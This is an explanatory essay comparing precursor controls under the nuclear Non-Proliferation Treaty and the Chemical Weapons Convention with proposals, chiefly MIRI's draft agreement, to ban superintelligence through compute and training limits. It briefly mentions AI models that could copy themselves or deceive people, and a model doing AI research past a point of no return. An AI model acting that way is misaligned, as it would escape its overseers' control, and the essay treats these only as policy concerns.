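# Precursor controls in chemical and nuclear arms control as models for AI

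## What chemical and nuclear treaties restrict before a weapon exists

Precursor controls are rules on the materials, equipment and activities that lead up to a weapon. Strictly, a precursor is a chemical reactant used to produce a toxic chemical. More broadly, it is any material, equipment or capability that is a step toward a weapon, such as uranium ore, an enrichment plant or, in recent proposals about artificial intelligence, a large cluster of computer chips. Most of the world's experience with such rules comes from two treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997.

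Some people who want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, want the prohibition to work in the same way. They argue that a ban that applied only once such a system existed would come too late. The comparison needs some care because the two treaties ban weapons (though the NPT lets five of its members keep theirs) and seldom forbid precursors. Most precursors stay legal if states declare them, count them and let inspectors examine them.

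### How a weapon comes about

A nuclear weapon begins with uranium. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) divided the work into three problems: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of suitable quality and quantity from it, and using that to make a weapon. Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, is material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in nature to typically under 5% for reactor fuel, or about 90% for a bomb. Plutonium is produced in a reactor, then separated from the used fuel in another plant.

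The early stages take years and leave things that outsiders can see, such as mines, factories, power lines and foreign purchases. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Barnard and his co-authors expected such plants to stay that way but warned that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuges that later replaced them do need far less space and power, so the early stages can become harder to see.

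Near the end of the chain, little work remains to produce weapons-grade uranium, and Iran is the current example. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*, from September 2026, cites an International Atomic Energy Agency figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. His inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The stock is small enough to fit in a truck, unlike the mines and plants needed to produce it.

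A chemical weapon starts from industrial chemicals, many of which are also used to make pesticides, plastics or medicines. Chemists turn these into precursors and the precursors into a toxic agent, which is then loaded into a munition or another device that spreads it. The last steps can be done quickly in a modest building. Buying tonnes of precursors and the equipment to handle them takes longer and leaves orders, shipping records and customs records. These records are more ambiguous evidence of a weapons program than an enrichment plant in the desert, because a legitimate pesticide maker leaves the same ones.

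The early chemical steps may also be getting harder to detect. In *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*, Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025) describe two warnings from scientific advisers to the body that enforces the chemical treaty. Someone could 3D-print chemical equipment to get around export controls, or could make hazardous compounds in the small, movable reactors used for continuous-flow chemistry, which runs a reaction as a steady stream instead of in batches. Clapham and Hotchkiss give no case of such misuse.

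### The treaties and the agencies that check them

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which use accounting, surveillance and inspection to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to remaining without nuclear weapons. The exceptions are the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT and five states that belong to no such treaty.

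The NPT has no organisation of its own, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance. The agency was founded in 1957, thirteen years before the treaty took effect, with two jobs that are somewhat in tension. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, it promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and administers safeguards against military use. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) lists 182 member states, but a state can accept safeguards without joining. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

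Unlike the NPT, the CWC allows no member to keep the weapon. According to FDD (2021), each party commits never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons", to destroy any it has, and to declare every year its stocks and locations of the sensitive chemicals and precursors that the treaty lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. It lists 193 member states and four countries that are not members.

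The record on destroying declared weapons is strong. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who both work for the OPCW, report that in July 2023, after 26 years, it verified the destruction of the last chemical weapon in its members' declared stockpiles. Those stockpiles totalled more than 72,000 tonnes of agents and precursors, which excludes anything a state may have left undeclared. Inspection also costs money every year, even when there is nothing left to destroy. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) quotes the organisation's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, telling members in November that all divisions of her secretariat would pause operational activities from 1 December. Members had not paid about 20 million euros, roughly a quarter of the budget.

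### The same chain for AI

Building an advanced AI model also takes several steps. Manufacturers make specialised chips, and a developer installs thousands of them in data centres. During training, the chips carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as training compute, to adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. The final numbers are the model weights. To deploy the model, the developer runs the weights on chips again and connects the model to users, software and other tools.

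As with nuclear weapons, the slow and conspicuous part of developing advanced AI comes first. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre for the largest training runs needs land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Once a model is trained, its weights are a file that can be copied in hours at most, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. This last stage is harder to police than its nuclear counterpart because an accountant can notice that plutonium is missing, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

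Baker therefore looks to the training run, and the chips that carry it out, to verify an AI treaty. He concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be reduced to ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion depends heavily on the preparation. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing their owners' data, and governments would have to set up at least a partial inspection system that they could later expand. Baker assesses only verification, not whether states would agree to such a treaty.

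### The plan of 1946

The idea of stopping a weapon at its early steps is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. After about seven weeks they delivered what is usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

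Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started with, in which nations would outlaw the bomb and inspectors would check that they complied. Peaceful and military work are the same through most of their stages, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that looked the same either way. The practical burden also appalled the group. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Capable people would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also soon fall behind, and the group argued that nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose working principle he has never heard of. The underlying problem was rivalry, because as long as nations ran such plants,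 each would suspect its neighbours, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat.

They proposed instead to take the dangerous steps away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It alone would enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium in quantity, and conduct research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could continue activities that could not by themselves supply material for a weapon, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors.

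If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation from the day it opens, and no one has to prove what the ore was for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They wanted such signals to come early enough for other countries to act. For one type of civilian power reactor, they estimated that a government that seized the fuel might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

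The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable and on rich deposits of it occurring in relatively few places. Barnard and his colleagues conceded that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been drawn from clay or iron. They also expected the border between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the authority to keep redrawing it. Anyone who borrows the plan for AI has to identify what takes the place of uranium. Chips are the usual candidate, and it matters a good deal whether they will stay as indispensable as uranium has.

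Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to represent the United States, took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the international authority and added punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto. It also wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before a system of control was set up, rather than after. The American text did little to reassure Moscow on this point. Acheson's committee had noted, when it sent the consultants' work to the Secretary of State, that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily at the outset. The Soviet Union blocked the proposal and tested its own bomb in 1949.

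Nobody has tried international ownership of the dangerous steps on that scale. In 1946 the consultants called national ownership with inspections hopeless, but two decades later governments settled on something close to it. Under the NPT, nations run their own enrichment plants and inspectors check them. This has worked better than the consultants predicted, though not well enough to prove them wrong. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of IAEA safeguards. An earlier version repeatedly missed secret facilities, but each of those weapons programmes was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. North Korea instead announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later, using plutonium from its own reactor.

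### Five things a regime can do with a precursor

People on both sides of the debate over AI treaties talk about "controlling" chips or training runs. The word can mean any of five measures, which differ in how much they require of a country and how they fail.

- To *forbid* a precursor is to make having it, or doing it, illegal. The plan of 1946 would have forbidden any nation to mine uranium. The CWC forbids by purpose instead: a precursor that a state holds for making weapons counts as a chemical weapon, and the same substance in a pesticide factory does not.
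- To *cap* it is to allow it up to a set amount. A CWC member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest of the treaty's three lists, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- To *license* it is to allow it to those who have permission in advance. Under the 1946 plan, nations would have run small research reactors on licence from the authority. Baker imagines an AI version in which an independent safety auditor has to approve certain high-risk training runs before they start.
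- To *declare and inspect* is to allow it and check the books. NPT members without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and IAEA inspectors measure it. No general ceiling applies.
- To *deny it to outsiders* is to refuse to sell it to countries that have not accepted the rules. CWC members may not ship chemicals on the two stricter lists to the four countries outside the treaty.

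Inspectors have to establish different things under different types of restriction. Under a flat prohibition, finding the forbidden object proves a violation. A cap requires them to measure a quantity, and measurements have error margins. Under a licence, they have to check whether the operator has stayed within its terms. Where a treaty only requires declarations, the offence is a mismatch between declared and actual stocks, so a state can gather nearly everything it needs for a weapon without breaking a rule. The consultants of 1946 feared this situation most. Denying exports requires no access to the target country, but it stops working once another seller steps in or the buyer learns to make the goods at home.

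Regimes combine these measures according to how dangerous a precursor is and how widely it is needed for legitimate purposes. Chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list are subject to a cap on quantity, yearly declarations, inspections and a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. A factory handling a common industrial chemical on the mildest list may have to do little more than file a declaration and accept an occasional inspection.

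## Why a superintelligence ban might need limits on earlier steps

People who have tried to write a treaty banning superintelligence also limit earlier steps, mainly large training runs. They think a ban on superintelligence alone would be nearly impossible to enforce in time.

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, made the legal part of this case in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, posted on the internet forum LessWrong in September 2025. She writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but her reasoning also applies to superintelligence. Campaigners often ask governments to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025) objects that this wording defines the banned AI by its outcome, so the rule cannot take effect until the damage has happened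 and nobody is left to enforce it.

This overstates the problem a little. A system that could cause extinction has that ability before it does any harm, just as a bomb is dangerous before it goes off. A regulator could ban the system in time if it had some way to show what the system could do. So the argument needs a further claim about what anyone can know in advance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It states that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Developers mostly find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Scher and colleagues argue that this may be too late, because once a dangerous model exists,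 governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, and controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training.

They also argue that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. One candidate is a model good enough to do AI research itself, which could lead to far more capable successors within months or a few years. A developer might train such a model by accident, expecting it to be only somewhat better than the last. If a developer can pass the point of no return without warning, a rule has to apply to an earlier step that an inspector can measure before training starts.

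Scher and colleagues cite no evidence for their claim about prediction, though much of their argument depends on it. Not knowing where the danger begins is a reason to set a limit early, but it also means nobody knows how early, and a low limit will forbid many useful models that would have harmed no one. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand could accept all their reasoning about timing and still decide that a ban was not worthwhile.

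Lawyers are at least familiar with punishing someone before any harm occurs. Hernandez notes that under the European Union's data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. US export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Her other example, European product liability, fits less well because victims can claim only after a defective product has caused damage, although they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

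### The MIRI draft agreement

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published the draft in November 2025. Two months earlier, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The draft sets out what governments could do if that is right. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely, while letting people keep using today's AI.

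The draft agreement would give the United States and China most of the say over what other countries may do, although, unlike the NPT, it lets no country keep what it forbids. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus, and either could veto the technical body in charge of inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join, some under threat of sanctions.

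The draft acknowledges that the political will for all this does not exist, and judges that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, for instance after a near miss. It also proposes a gradual approach in which the two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could check. Sudden support for other policies is no reason to expect the same for this one. The gradual approach is the stronger part of the reply, because some early steps would be useful even if the full treaty never followed.

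Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), or to try to. It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The phrase "as described in this Agreement" limits this second ban to what later articles list, including training runs above a certain size, large groups of chips outside monitored sites, and some kinds of research. Without that phrase, the article might cover almost any AI research, or the design of a faster chip.

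Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as any AI with cognitive abilities so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is the kind of definition that Hernandez warns against, and no inspector could safely test whether an AI meets it. The draft therefore uses a legal presumption: if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only how large the training run was, not what the model might have done.

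MIRI modelled Article I on the first article of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states get them. The draft goes further by requiring each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries that have not joined. Scher and colleagues cite a protocol on blinding lasers as an example of banning a weapon before it comes into use, but they note that it does not try to keep anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Neither treaty is a precedent for banning the steps that lead to a weapon.

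They think precedent can show that governments are able to adopt a measure, but not whether the measure will work. One of their examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that governments will sometimes accept a limit below what they already have, but Japan renounced it in 1934 and the naval race resumed.

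### What the nuclear numbers do

Hernandez presents nuclear treaties as the model to copy and says they succeeded by banning specific, measurable precursors: nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. These are real standards, but none is a treaty prohibition in force.

The plutonium and uranium figures are what the IAEA calls significant quantities. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. (The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235 in the enriched uranium, so the material weighs more.) The agency's goal is for its inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity from a facility between one accounting date and the next. A country that declares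 its plutonium and accepts inspection may own far more than 8 kg.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for, and it does not mark the point at which a bomb becomes possible. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any proposal to change the figure becomes a political dispute among its members.

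The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), through which 35 countries coordinate their export policies. By its own description, the MTCR is an informal political understanding with no legally binding obligations, and it has no system for checking compliance. Members are supposed to refuse exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg a distance of 300 km, except on rare occasions. The guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of factories for making such systems. They do not stop a member from building the missiles for itself.

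The nuclear test ban at least has a treaty text. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints Article I, which forbids any nuclear explosion and sets no yield threshold. But the 1996 treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them still have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Testing is also a late step to regulate, because a country needs a nuclear device before it can test one.

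A weaker form of Hernandez's argument holds. Nuclear agreements attach consequences to measurable things well before a new country has a bomb, which gives other governments a chance to act. But the usual consequence is an inspection or a refused export licence. Hernandez could have chosen better examples of binding limits, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne cap on the most dangerous listed chemicals. Another is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, cited by Scher and colleagues, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Even these let states continue the activity up to the cap. A treaty that prohibited large training runs in civilian industry would be stricter than most of the nuclear rules its supporters compare it to, so the record of those rules is only indirect evidence of how well such a treaty would work.

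### Vague laws and short slogans

Hernandez was partly answering Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had doubted that the definition of AGI is much of an obstacle. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Benson-Tilsen says he knows "roughly nothing about policy" but points out that courts deal with things nobody can see directly, such as what a killer intended and believed, which determines whether a killing is murder. As he understands it, conspiracy law applies at an even earlier stage. He presumes that the authorities would close down a company founded to blow up a city with a nuclear bomb well before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if its staff had only done theory on a whiteboard. He also expects a ban to slow the work even if people could physically evade it, because researchers want to publish and want their society to think well of them.

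Hernandez replies that ordinary law can tolerate mistakes. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible wrong, but civilisation survives it. That is true, but the conspiracy example still shows that the law can act before harm occurs without a numerical threshold. A ban based on intent might work well against companies that announce superhuman AI as their goal, as many now do, but it would work less well once they stopped announcing it. Unlike a limit on training, it would also miss a developer who sincerely but wrongly expected the next model to be harmless, which is the kind of accident that Scher and colleagues most want to prevent.

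Another objection, from a commenter on Hernandez's post, was that "Ban AGI" could be a good slogan without being a good law. Campaigners for the US assault weapons ban of 1994 needed only a short phrase, while the statute listed makes and models, physical features of guns, and magazines that held more than ten rounds. Hernandez agreed that campaigns may talk about extinction, but she objects when a legislator asks for specifics and the campaigner repeats the slogan.

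Another reader said most proposals for a ban already limit computing power or chips, and Hernandez conceded her claim was "probably too broad". She had been referring to wording she often sees in advocacy. Her criticism therefore applies to some campaign material but not to the MIRI draft, which backs its loose definition with numbers.

### AI has no known critical mass

Those numbers lack the experimental basis that nuclear ones have. Physicists can work out how much plutonium or uranium-235 will sustain a chain reaction without building a bomb, by firing neutrons at atomic nuclei and measuring what comes out. A commenter under Hernandez's post pointed out that nobody knows the critical mass for AGI. Experiments on small models have not shown how much training would make a large one uncontrollable, and a ban would be meant to stop anyone from training the large one to find out.

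The IAEA could choose its 8 kg figure for plutonium knowing roughly how much material a bomb takes, though the agency warns in its glossary against confusing that figure with a critical mass. Scher and colleagues had no comparable knowledge. They describe the thresholds in their draft as best guesses and say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. That scale also changes as developers find ways to get more from the same amount of computing, whereas the critical mass of a given form of plutonium is fixed.

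The same commenter suggested that a treaty could instead define which systems are safe, treating every system as AGI unless its developer could show that it could not be, for example because it had learned only from narrow data such as protein structures. Someone objected that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. The reply was that people can recognise many safe things without knowing where the danger starts. For example, anything built to a 1925 design is not a nuclear weapon, because nobody had nuclear weapons then.

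Some campaigners at PauseAI similarly ask governments to halt AI development at the current level of capability. The MIRI draft also sets a low limit, capping the computing power used to train new models at a level that some existing models exceed. The draft's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

An early limit spares the drafters from having to find the dangerous threshold. It also reverses the burden of proof for a whole industry, so many developers would have to stop work that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The lack of a known equivalent to critical mass in AI is therefore a weaker objection to having an early limit than to trusting any particular one. Neither supporters nor opponents can show whether a given number is low enough or lower than necessary.

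### Obeying only the letter

A numerical limit also lets companies work out how much they can do without breaking the rule. Hernandez gives the example of multinationals, which arrange their taxes to stay just on the legal side of the line between avoidance and evasion and use audited books to prove it. Her rough guess is that they still achieve about 80% of what the law was supposed to stop. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

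Hernandez fears that governments would write an AGI ban along the lines of the EU's AI Act. The act bans selling, deploying and using certain systems, such as those that score people on their social behaviour, but a company may still build one in-house. The penalties are mainly fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense. She also expects that lawmakers without expert help would base the ban on computing power, because it is the easiest to measure, and that company lawyers would find the gaps.

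She proposes a more precise threshold with stronger penalties. Stronger penalties would help, but developers could exploit a precise threshold the way tax advisers exploit precise tax rules. She would prefer to test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself or deceive people, but these tests are also proxies, and developers could learn to satisfy them. The assault weapons ban had a similar problem. Another commenter on her post argued that many of its detailed criteria measured whether a gun looked military rather than how powerful it was, so more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

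A lawyer who works in Tokyo described an alternative in the comments. The lawyer said Japan's tax authority keeps its limits vague and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law, regardless of its wording. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but these do not protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernandez doubted that the method would work internationally, since companies could move their riskiest projects to more lenient countries. The lawyer answered that any worldwide treaty would need the power to stop that anyway. This is one practitioner's impression of one agency, and the method depends on companies trusting officials to use their discretion fairly. Rival governments would find it much harder to trust each other's inspectors in this way.

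Drafters of AI treaties have tried pairing a numerical limit with a broad prohibition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on principles from the NPT and the CWC and proposes banning AI systems that need more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop. Governments would regulate systems above 10²¹. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence by name, so a developer who reached either with less computing would still violate the treaty, although someone would have to detect the violation. The treaty calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and would require the parties to meet at least once a year to review them.

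Miotti's cap applied to possession and use as well as development. It would therefore have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. MIRI cites an estimate that GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The MIRI draft has the same upper limit for new training but allows continued use of existing models. It also restricts research, for which Miotti's treaty has no separate restriction.

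The two proposals also differ in who would close a loophole. Miotti left the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since each council member has a veto, a developer that found a way to stay under the limit would need the support of only the United States or China to keep the loophole open.

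## Sorting precursors by danger and civilian use

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1 and the lightest for Schedule 3. A single limit on AI training, such as 10²⁴ operations, only divides models into allowed and forbidden.

Article VI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives members the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals and their precursors for any purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. Inspectors must avoid "undue intrusion" into legitimate work, and governments must apply the rules without hampering economic development. Many ordinary industrial chemicals are toxic or could help to make something toxic, so banning them all would have closed factories that nobody suspected of making weapons. Negotiators therefore had to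 choose which chemicals to monitor and how closely.

### Which chemicals go on which list

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what members must consider before they list a chemical. For Schedule 1, which includes sarin and sulfur mustard, they consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a chemical weapon. They also consider whether it closely resembles an agent already on the list, is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or is a precursor in the last stage of making a listed agent, and whether it has little or no permitted use.

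Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Some are toxic enough to be used as weapons, and others are important for making them. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose similar risks but that industry may produce in bulk. Several have been used as weapons, including phosgene, which killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War. Phosgene is on this least restrictive list because manufacturers need large amounts of it to make plastics.

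The annex doesn't weight these criteria, so members have to judge each case. Phosgene, for example, was both a proven weapon and an industrial necessity, and members let industry keep making it in unlimited quantities as long as large producers declared their output and admitted inspectors.

### What each list requires

Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the limits for Schedule 1. Part VII, which covers Schedule 2, is reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Schedule 3 chemicals have a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes, according to the *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) from Britain's national authority, the UKNA, and an inspection threshold of 200 tonnes, according to India's authority, the NACWC.

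| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | None | None |
| Allowed purposes | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Any that the treaty permits | Any that the treaty permits |
| Declaration | Any production, except under 100 g a year in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes produced a year |
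| Routine inspection | Any declared facility | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Above 200 tonnes produced a year |
| Shipment abroad | To members only, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | To members only | To non-members only with a certificate of end use |

Schedule 2 has three declaration thresholds because the chemicals it covers differ so much. The lowest applies to one especially potent agent, the middle one to the other toxic chemicals in part A of the list, and the highest to the precursors in part B. A site has to count what it produces, processes or consumes. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up does not have to declare it.

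The annual limit on acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals stops a government from using up one tonne and immediately making another. Most production must happen in a single small, government-approved facility. Each reaction vessel can hold at most 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres can hold at most 500 litres in total. The production lines may not run continuously. A government that wanted to make tens of tonnes would therefore have to build a different plant. Outside the main facility, a country may make up to 10 kg a year at one other site for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical sites may also make up to 10 kg a year each.

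One tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, so the one-tonne ceiling is low only compared with the stockpiles that members have destroyed. It was a reasonable limit for negotiators who were mainly worried about armies, but it would be a poor one if a single small batch could do unlimited harm.

According to NACWC, inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but closer to seven for Schedule 3. Sites between the two thresholds submit declarations but get no routine inspections, so the OPCW collects information about many plants while its inspectors focus on the large ones. Inspectors may also visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch products.

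### Thiodiglycol

Ink makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but a weapons programme can use it as a precursor of sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists thiodiglycol in part B of Schedule 2 and sulfur mustard in Schedule 1.

Suppose a company in a member country blends six tonnes of thiodiglycol into ink every year. Under the treaty, this counts as "processing" because the thiodiglycol isn't turned into a different chemical, which would be "consumption". Both count toward the one-tonne threshold, so the company has to report to its government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. The declaration gives the plant's owner, address, activities and capacity, the tonnes processed, imported and exported, and the type of product the chemical went into. The government files a forecast at least 60 days before each year begins and the actual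 figures within 90 days after it ends. If the company wins a large order mid-year, the government has to declare the extra work at least five days before it starts.

At six tonnes the company gets no routine inspections. If it processes more than ten, the OPCW should make a first visit within a year of the first declaration. After that, the frequency depends partly on how much the site stores and how easily it could switch to making a toxic agent. The OPCW may make at most two routine visits a year, must give 48 hours' notice, and may stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more. Inspectors compare the company's records with its declaration and look for signs that someone has diverted thiodiglycol. They also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals.

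The company may sell thiodiglycol to customers in other member countries. Since 2000 it has not been allowed to sell any to the four countries outside the treaty, even to another ink maker. Finished ink with a low concentration of thiodiglycol usually needs no declaration, unless the quantity is large and the chemical is easy to recover.

These rules are weakest for small users. A government that wanted mustard could divide its thiodiglycol among many sites, each with less than a tonne, and none would need its own declaration. The government would still have to report national totals for imports and exports, country by country. Its suppliers' governments report the same trade, so a false figure might not match theirs. But a mismatch can have innocent causes, and comparing the figures would reveal little about thiodiglycol made domestically.

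The treaty also does not limit how much thiodiglycol a country may own. A country could hold thousands of tonnes and still comply with every threshold in Part VII, but a different rule determines whether the stock is legal.

### The rule behind the lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, such as for rocket fuel, and police may use some chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control.

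The reference to types and quantities makes the rule easier to apply, because inspectors cannot observe intentions directly. If a country has one small ink factory and 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol at a military depot, that is far more than the factory needs. An investigator could use the excess as evidence without finding a written order to make mustard gas.

The criterion applies whether or not a chemical is on a list. The Annex on Chemicals states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is not on any schedule, and cities use it to treat their water, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon. If a chemist alters a listed agent slightly so that it no longer matches the entry, the declarations and inspections required for listed chemicals no longer apply, but the ban still does. The criterion therefore addresses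 much of Hernandez's worry that companies would obey only the letter of a numerical rule.

Article VII extends the ban to private people. Each member must pass criminal laws against anything the treaty forbids states to do, and those laws must cover its citizens abroad. A cult that made an unlisted poison would therefore violate national law as well as the treaty's purpose.

The criterion makes work on unlisted weapons agents illegal, but routine inspectors look mainly at the listed chemicals and the larger chemical plants. A small laboratory working on an unlisted agent may go unnoticed until an intelligence agency hears of it or someone uses the agent. Protection against secret work is therefore much weaker for chemicals covered only by the criterion than for those that are also listed.

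### How the lists fell behind

According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first changed the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed before the treaty existed. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had made the programme public in the 1990s. Members listed the agents only after attackers used one in March 2018 to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The additions took effect in June 2020.

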